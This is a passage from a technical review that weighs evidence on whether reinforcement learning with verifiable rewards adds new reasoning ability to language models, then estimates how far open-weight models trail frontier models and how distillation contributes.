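| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the gain in accuracy and lowered pass@256 very little. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Base models also overtook their trained versions when the tests used Llama 3.1 8B or larger Qwen models, and when the tasks were programming or problems with images. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

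Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones. The trained model's answers are less varied, which explains part of its shortfall against the base model, but sampling from it more randomly didn't close the gap.

Distillation gave the opposite result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Training on R1's traces had therefore enabled the student to solve problems that its base could not solve in the same number of attempts, which counts against the view that such traces only activate existing ability. But that student learned from 800,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about students trained on a thousand.

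### Guessing, longer training and agents

A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a large k can reward varied guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. If that share is half, the trained model in the two-problem example gets credit for one problem and the untrained model for none.

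Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, counting an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model showed little advantage on easier tests and none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 graded the reasoning, and it may have favoured solutions in R1's style.

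Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success on the AIME, but not all of their success across benchmarks. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

Another objection is that most RLVR runs are too short and cover too few subjects. The ProRL project argued this in 2025. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed despite extensive sampling.

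Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested ProRL v2, a later model from the same project, and 19 other released models. Yang divided each accuracy gain into the parts that came from finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. On physics, at the limit of about 8,000 tokens used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain came from finishing more often. Across the 20 models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Only five still counted as newly solved after further sampling and a reading of the solutions.

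With only eight attempts, a starting model can easily miss a problem every time by chance, which should have made new ability look more common. However, the definition is strict in another way, since a problem doesn't count as newly solved if the starting model ran out of tokens on even one attempt. All 20 models also started from versions that already reasoned at length, so the results don't show what RLVR adds to a plain base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined one plain base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found that part of the gain on hard problems came from the trained model no longer stopping without a final answer.

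Results from agents and coding look more favourable to new ability, but amplification of existing ability could also explain them. In *KARL* (2026), a version of GLM-4.5-Air trained to find and use information did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. If training raised the success rate on every problem from 5% to 40%, the starting model would solve 56% of them in sixteen attempts and the trained model would solve 64% in two. *PRISM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model gradually learned to solve coding problems it had failed sixteen times out of sixteen. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail it sixteen times in a row 72% of the time, so the Granite model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally.

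Reinforcement learning can avoid lowering pass@k at large k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to pretraining checkpoints and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) achieved far larger gains by using a teacher. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on teacher solutions to about 20 problems that it solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base model, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Much of the gain probably came from the teacher, as in distillation.

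### An experiment that would separate the two views

If RLVR only amplifies abilities the base model already has, nearly all the problems that the base model fails in all of 10,000 attempts should stay unsolved after training. If it adds ability, the trained model should solve some of them reliably. A fair test would need problems whose answers are not guessable, the same generous token limit for both models, and a base model with public training data, so that researchers could rule out memorised solutions. It would also need a record of every success on the training problems, since a single lucky solution might be enough to start the learning.

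Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, comes closest, using small models and an artificial task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three models each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, but showed them no sequences that mixed the two. None of the models solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. Qu then ran the same RLVR procedure on all three, and repeated the experiment with versions that had first seen 100 worked examples of mixed sequences.

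| Model | Mixed examples seen | pass@64 before RLVR (%) | pass@64 after RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3 | 99.1 |

Qu found that before RLVR, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RLVR to build a skill that the test had measured as absent. Like Gemma, the two Qwen models had mastered both operations, but RLVR did not help them until they had seen some complete solutions.

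*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why both sides have real evidence. It argues that RLVR makes the model more reliable at steps it can already perform, which lets it complete long solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but no realistic number of samples from the base model would have contained the solution.

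Before training, it is useful for a small team to measure how many of the training problems the base model can solve in 64 or 256 attempts each. If it solves almost none, the team should first fine-tune it on complete solutions or find easier problems.

### Random rewards and the Qwen problem

How much RLVR achieves can depend more on the base model than on the reward. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Even rewards for wrong answers produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math models. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains were largely absent on AIME 2025.

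Random rewards should favour no answer over another on average, because they give every answer an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability, introduces a bias. A token that starts at a probability of 0.10 soon reaches its upper limit, but one that starts at 0.90 never does, because its limit would be above 1. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in program code, which suits maths problems. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter.

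Memorisation is another possible cause. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers. Some of the reported gains may also only make up for an unsuitable prompt, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can substantially change a Qwen-Math model's starting score.

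Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues found similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). They trained successive checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2 7B with random rewards. Checkpoints from the main part of pretraining improved little, but some runs improved greatly when they started from checkpoints taken after the start of midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected set of data.

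One experiment gave identical answers and identical random rewards to two checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and a later one from early midtraining. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5, but nearly all of the 4.5 came from one run of 16, which went from 13.5% to 80%. When the later checkpoint wrote the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 on average and the later one 13.7, which is better evidence that the starting model matters. Checkpoints with the same score can also improve by different amounts. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

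A large gain on one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence for a recipe. The recipe should also work on other model families and on problems newer than the models, and it should clearly beat a run with random rewards. Much of the evidence on community recipes doesn't meet this standard. *s1*, *LIMO* and Li's comparison of preference losses all relied on Qwen2.5, although *LIMO* showed that better solutions produced better results. To allow cleaner tests, Ettinger and colleagues released versions of Olmo 3 trained with RLVR directly from the base model, on problems they had checked against all of its earlier training data.

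### New facts

Post-training can greatly improve a model's reasoning while leaving its factual recall almost unchanged. In Ai2's tests, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct scored 15.7 on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 28.0 on PopQA, a test of facts that includes many obscure ones. The model DeepSeek distilled from R1 using the same pretrained base scored 70.3 and 26.7.

Fine-tuning is also a poor way to add facts. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues reported that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than ones it already partly knew, and that learning the unfamiliar facts made it more likely to state falsehoods. The model probably learned them slowly because a fine-tuning set may state a fact only once, while pretraining usually presents it many times in different wordings.

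The falsehoods have a plausible explanation too. Suppose a model has never learned who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in *High Society*, and a developer trains it to answer "Frank Sinatra". Many such examples reward the model for naming somebody plausible when it has no stored fact, and it may do the same on other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that the problem grows with the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data. It also cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, so "Frank Sinatra" might start to appear in answers about other films.

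*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes many of these errors to forgetting, because learning new facts damages old ones. It proposes a form of self-distillation that limits how far the model's outputs drift while it learns. If the developer wants to teach a task but no new facts, freezing some parameters protects the model's existing knowledge. Thinking Machines used a related repair, but its model still answered only 41% of the questions about company documents correctly, so a group with such documents would often do better to put the relevant one in the prompt.

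Ordinary distillation may also make a small student model more likely to fabricate facts, because it trains the student on a strong teacher's answers, which contain many facts the student never learned.

### Instruction data before post-training begins

Recent base models have often learned to do more than continue ordinary text, contrary to what many of these comparisons assume. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining data, then on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data focused on maths, code and general knowledge. They included instructions with answers and reasoning traces in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. Including this material raised the average score on their base-model evaluations from 48.8 to 50.7, before any post-training.

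A comparison with a base model trained on synthetic traces can't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If RLVR only amplifies solutions that the Olmo 3 base model could already produce, the model may have learned some of them from synthetic traces in midtraining. The same doubt applies to the claim that a few hundred examples are enough to activate reasoning. Qwen2.5 may have gained more than Qwen1.5 from the *LIMO* solutions because it had already seen many similar ones. Alibaba has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check.

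Some outside groups could afford to run midtraining themselves. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about a day and a half on 1,024 processors, which would cost roughly $74,000 at Ai2's hourly rate. Ai2 also publishes the checkpoints from before midtraining, so a group could start from one and add complete solutions to the midtraining data, like those Qu's Qwen models needed before RLVR could improve them.

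## How far open models remain behind the frontier

Few tests allow a direct comparison between a community model and the leading models, because different groups test different models. One that does is Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of 89 command-line tasks that the OpenThoughts-Agent project used. The project's largest model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, was the best open-data agent that Raoof and colleagues found in June 2026 among models of up to 32 billion parameters built on Qwen3 or an older base. The table compares it with stronger models. The scores of the two closed models come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard of the same month, and those of Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM 5.2 come from a later edition by Vals AI.

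| Model | Developer | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before agent training | Alibaba | 7.5 |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | OpenThoughts | 26.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 58.4 |
| GLM 5.2 (open weights) | Z.ai | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Anthropic | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | OpenAI | 73.2 |

The community gap on this test is 47 points, while the open-weight GLM 5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about five. OpenThoughts' training added 18.7 points to Qwen3-32B, closing a little over a quarter of its gap to GPT-5.5. That is a large gain for a project that used only public data and supervised fine-tuning, but the model still ranks low on the test. Snorkel AI counts 142 published entries, with a median score of 44%.

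Model size explains little of the community gap, since Qwen 3.8 27B is smaller than OpenThinkerAgent-32B but solved more than twice as many tasks. The base model's age probably explains more. Raoof and colleagues used Qwen3, a 2025 model, as their base throughout to keep their experiments comparable, although other groups had already moved to Qwen 3.5. The same recipe would probably score much higher on a newer base.

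The five-point laboratory gap probably understates how far GLM 5.2 trails the frontier. Terminal-Bench's developers built version 3.0 because models could already solve many of the old tasks, which left the leading scores close together. On the new version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8%. GLM 5.2, released in the same month as Fable 5, solved 5.1%.

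### Measuring the laboratory gap in months

The gap in points between open and closed models depends on how hard the test is, so most analysts instead measure how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score.

Raschka measures the lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

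As the Kimi figures show, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Suppose each new open leader starts 64 days behind and is replaced after 100 days. The lag then climbs from 64 to 164 days and averages 114. Release-day figures, which developers like to announce, make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. To allow for the margin of error in each score, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has an estimated score of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5. Both scores have margins of error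 of several points, so Kimi could count as level despite its lower estimate.

Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. If an open model must have the higher estimate to count as caught up, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate applies only to that model, which may not have been the best open model at the time.

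The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity with two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other tests use simulated networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long sequence of steps on its own. On one network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

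Mozilla also gives an estimate based on time-horizon data from METR, an evaluation group. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

| Source | What it measures | Open model or period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
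| Epoch AI | General index, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Its own set of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 edition | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

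The last row comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work on the subject. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The general indexes thus give shorter lags than most of the specialised tests.

All of these figures show the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, so they can't show how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. This matters in cybersecurity, where AISI saw unusually large jumps in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was still significantly below the newest frontier models.

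### Is catch-up getting faster?

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the strongest case that it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period, because developers build each benchmark for the models of its day and lose interest once models can solve it. They therefore divide the period into three eras and choose several benchmarks for each. They scale the results on each benchmark so that the era's best is 100, then average each model's scores. They use these averages to measure how long an open model took to match the closed model that opened the era.

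| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The first figure is measured from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time roughly halves with each era. They attribute this to a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new method and moves ahead, and the others then work out what it did.

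The trend covers only three eras, and the result depends on which closed model starts each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own agent tests. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, the time falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of halving.

The lag can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. Suppose closed models gain 10 points a year and open models trail by 10 points, which is a lag of 12 months. If both then improve twice as fast, the lag drops to six months, but open models still trail by 10 points. Progress has sped up. By SemiAnalysis's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days during the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. While open developers were catching up with Opus 4.5, the two companies released about three more models.

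Other measurements do not show the gap narrowing in general. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, judged in February that the gap was holding at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. AISI's tests, however, support SemiAnalysis, since the lag in cybersecurity had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Overall, there is good evidence that open models have kept pace with a frontier that moves faster every year, which Lambert had not expected given the difference in resources, but much weaker evidence that they are catching up.

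### What distorts the figures

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, a copy of the official leaderboard from April 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 79.8% with one harness and 62.9% with another. That 17-point gap is three times GPT-5.5's lead over GLM 5.2. Scores can also vary widely for the same model and harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program scored 82.0% on the official leaderboard but 57.3% in Vals AI's tests, where it spent only about three minutes per task and so probably did much less reasoning.

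Benchmark tasks can be faulty. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, which raised one model's score by 12.1%. Scores also vary by chance. On the repaired version, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1%, each with a margin of about two points, so the results don't show which is better. Small differences in score can become large differences in time, because an open model that falls just short of one closed release is counted as level with the release before it. Epoch AI's two rules for handling uncertainty give estimates that differ by two months on the same data.

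Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is a more serious problem because it favours one side of the comparison. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing the questions, by building reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the test's, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. The model then does better on the test than on real work of the same kind.

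Benchmarks with private questions offer some protection against training on the test, and open models lag further behind on them. A 2026 comparison covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, mostly five points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had since grown.

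Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. People who run private tests usually avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service. They use other companies that host the model, and its scores can drop if the host has set it up incorrectly. Closed laboratories have also had access to some private questions. OpenAI, for example, has had access to much of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and this access could inflate the lead of closed models. But Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

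Averages can hide large weaknesses too. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on the repaired Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8, although the developers ran most of these tests themselves. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider still when models had to find several facts in a million-token text, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finding 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. SemiAnalysis's staff say they prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the firm's own composite.

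Every estimate here compares publicly available models, but closed laboratories often finish a model long before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, and estimate that Anthropic held Fable 5 for about 114. Suppose a closed model is released 114 days after training, and an open model is released 64 days later, 20 days after its own training. The two developers are then 158 days apart in what they can build. Some models are never released, so the true gap between the laboratories is probably larger than any published lag.

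### How much of the progress comes from distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges in total, including more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from its own records. It also argued that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

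The dispute exists because nearly everyone trains on other models' output. Lambert responded to the allegations in his newsletter, Interconnects, by pointing out that providers had banned the use of their models to build competitors for years but had taken no action against smaller developers. He describes distillation as a way to buy computing power by the token, which suits any group that can't buy processors. Ai2 relied on donated computing time to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3.

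The number of exchanges gives only a rough idea of what the companies gained. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is several times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. Under the same assumption, it was between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. But the models distilled from R1 started far below it, and a model already near the frontier has less to gain from the same amount of text.

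In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models, now called Z.ai) did together. According to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's essay, distillation (training on a stronger model's output) reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If a company has a tenth as much compute as its rival and distillation makes that three times as effective, it still has the equivalent of only three-tenths of the rival's.

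The evidence for this estimate is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another hint comes from OpenAI's small models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini does much worse on some benchmarks. These examples concern training data and model size, and neither is easy to convert into compute.

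Lambert thinks distillation's share of the final result is shrinking. In a later post, he argues that it matters mostly in supervised fine-tuning, which once supplied most of the gains from post-training. Reinforcement learning now supplies much more of them, and it requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which no other model can generate. Even in fine-tuning, the strongest model is often a poor teacher, as the OpenThoughts experiments showed. Lambert adds that Fable 5 appeared too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. He expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics.

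The technology analyst Ben Thompson takes the opposite view. According to Lambert, Thompson argues that distillation now also happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. A stronger model could grade a student model's attempts, and Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude this way. Lambert replies that the numbers were very small, that such grading is unreliable, and that using the most expensive models as graders throughout a large run would cost too much.

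The reported numbers support Lambert on this point. About a fifth of Olmo 3's 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts needed a model as judge. With eight answers to each, one pass over them would take about 168,000 judgements, slightly more than all the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Those exchanges would be enough for an experiment but not for a frontier training run. This comparison doesn't cover use that Anthropic didn't detect, or other companies' models. Lambert's position is also less one-sided than the exchange with Thompson suggests, since he wrote in February that constant distillation probably explains a large part of why open models keep up.

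Both sides could be right, because distillation can shorten the lag by quickly bringing a laboratory close to what others have already done, even as it contributes less and less to the final score. A clear test would be to train the same base model twice with the same reinforcement learning, once after fine-tuning on answers from a rival's model and once after fine-tuning only on answers from the laboratory's own models. No laboratory has published such a comparison at the scale of Kimi K3.

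### What frontier training adds

The leading laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments and much less for final training runs. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason why companies with little compute can't keep up through better ideas alone. Researchers need a large model to test whether a new method still works at that scale, and some methods save more compute at larger scales. Copying a method takes less compute than developing one, but it still takes time. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the rival will have made further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need for experiments.

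The final training runs also differ in size. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels this figure speculative. Its estimates for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 5.8 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴, or about one-eleventh and one-seventh as many. Chinese companies also face export controls on advanced chips, and Epoch AI thinks the difference in compute is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

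Reinforcement learning for agents needs task environments, which are computer systems set up with files, tools and a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. A maths problem needs only an answer key, but an environment for repairing software needs a working copy of the software, a real fault and tests that the agent can't cheat. Lambert says that finding good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments, is now often the hardest part of building a training set. Companies with many paying customers also learn which tasks matter from their customers.

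Releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data and environments used to train it. The DeepSeek V4 paper has more than 50 pages on the model's design and training but, as Raoof and colleagues point out, only two paragraphs on the training data. A community group can download the trained model but can't reuse the environments it was trained in.

Because reinforcement learning on one skill can damage others, large developers also train many specialists and combine them into one model. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a developer makes several copies of one model and trains each on a single field, such as mathematics, coding or web search. A student model then answers prompts from all the fields, and the specialist in each prompt's field acts as the teacher, scoring every token of the answer. The loss is the same as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

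The coding specialist may have become worse at conversation, but this does little harm because it never scores conversations. Different teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run in one field doesn't affect the others. All the teachers come from the same model, so they share a tokeniser, which avoids the main practical obstacle to using an outside teacher. The student can still lose some ability when the specialists are combined if two fields call for conflicting behaviour on similar prompts.

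The open-weight models MiMo-V2-Flash from Xiaomi, DeepSeek V4, and Nemotron 3 Ultra from NVIDIA all use versions of this method, so merging specialists is not limited to closed laboratories. A small group could do it too, as AMD did with two teachers for Instella-MoE, but would first have to pay for a reinforcement learning run in each field.

The best open-weight laboratories can also run reinforcement learning at scale. Lambert judges from the Chinese laboratories' published research that they have excellent systems for it, despite their shortage of processors. They most clearly lack compute for experiments. Outsiders cannot tell how their task environments compare with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. They also have fewer strong private models to use in training, whereas a closed laboratory can use an unreleased model to help train the ones it sells.

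However, owning more computing power doesn't guarantee a model closer to the frontier. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, but in December 2026 its Ergo model was 84 days further behind the frontier than a model from Moonshot, a far smaller company. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much of its computing power the Ergo team could use, though.
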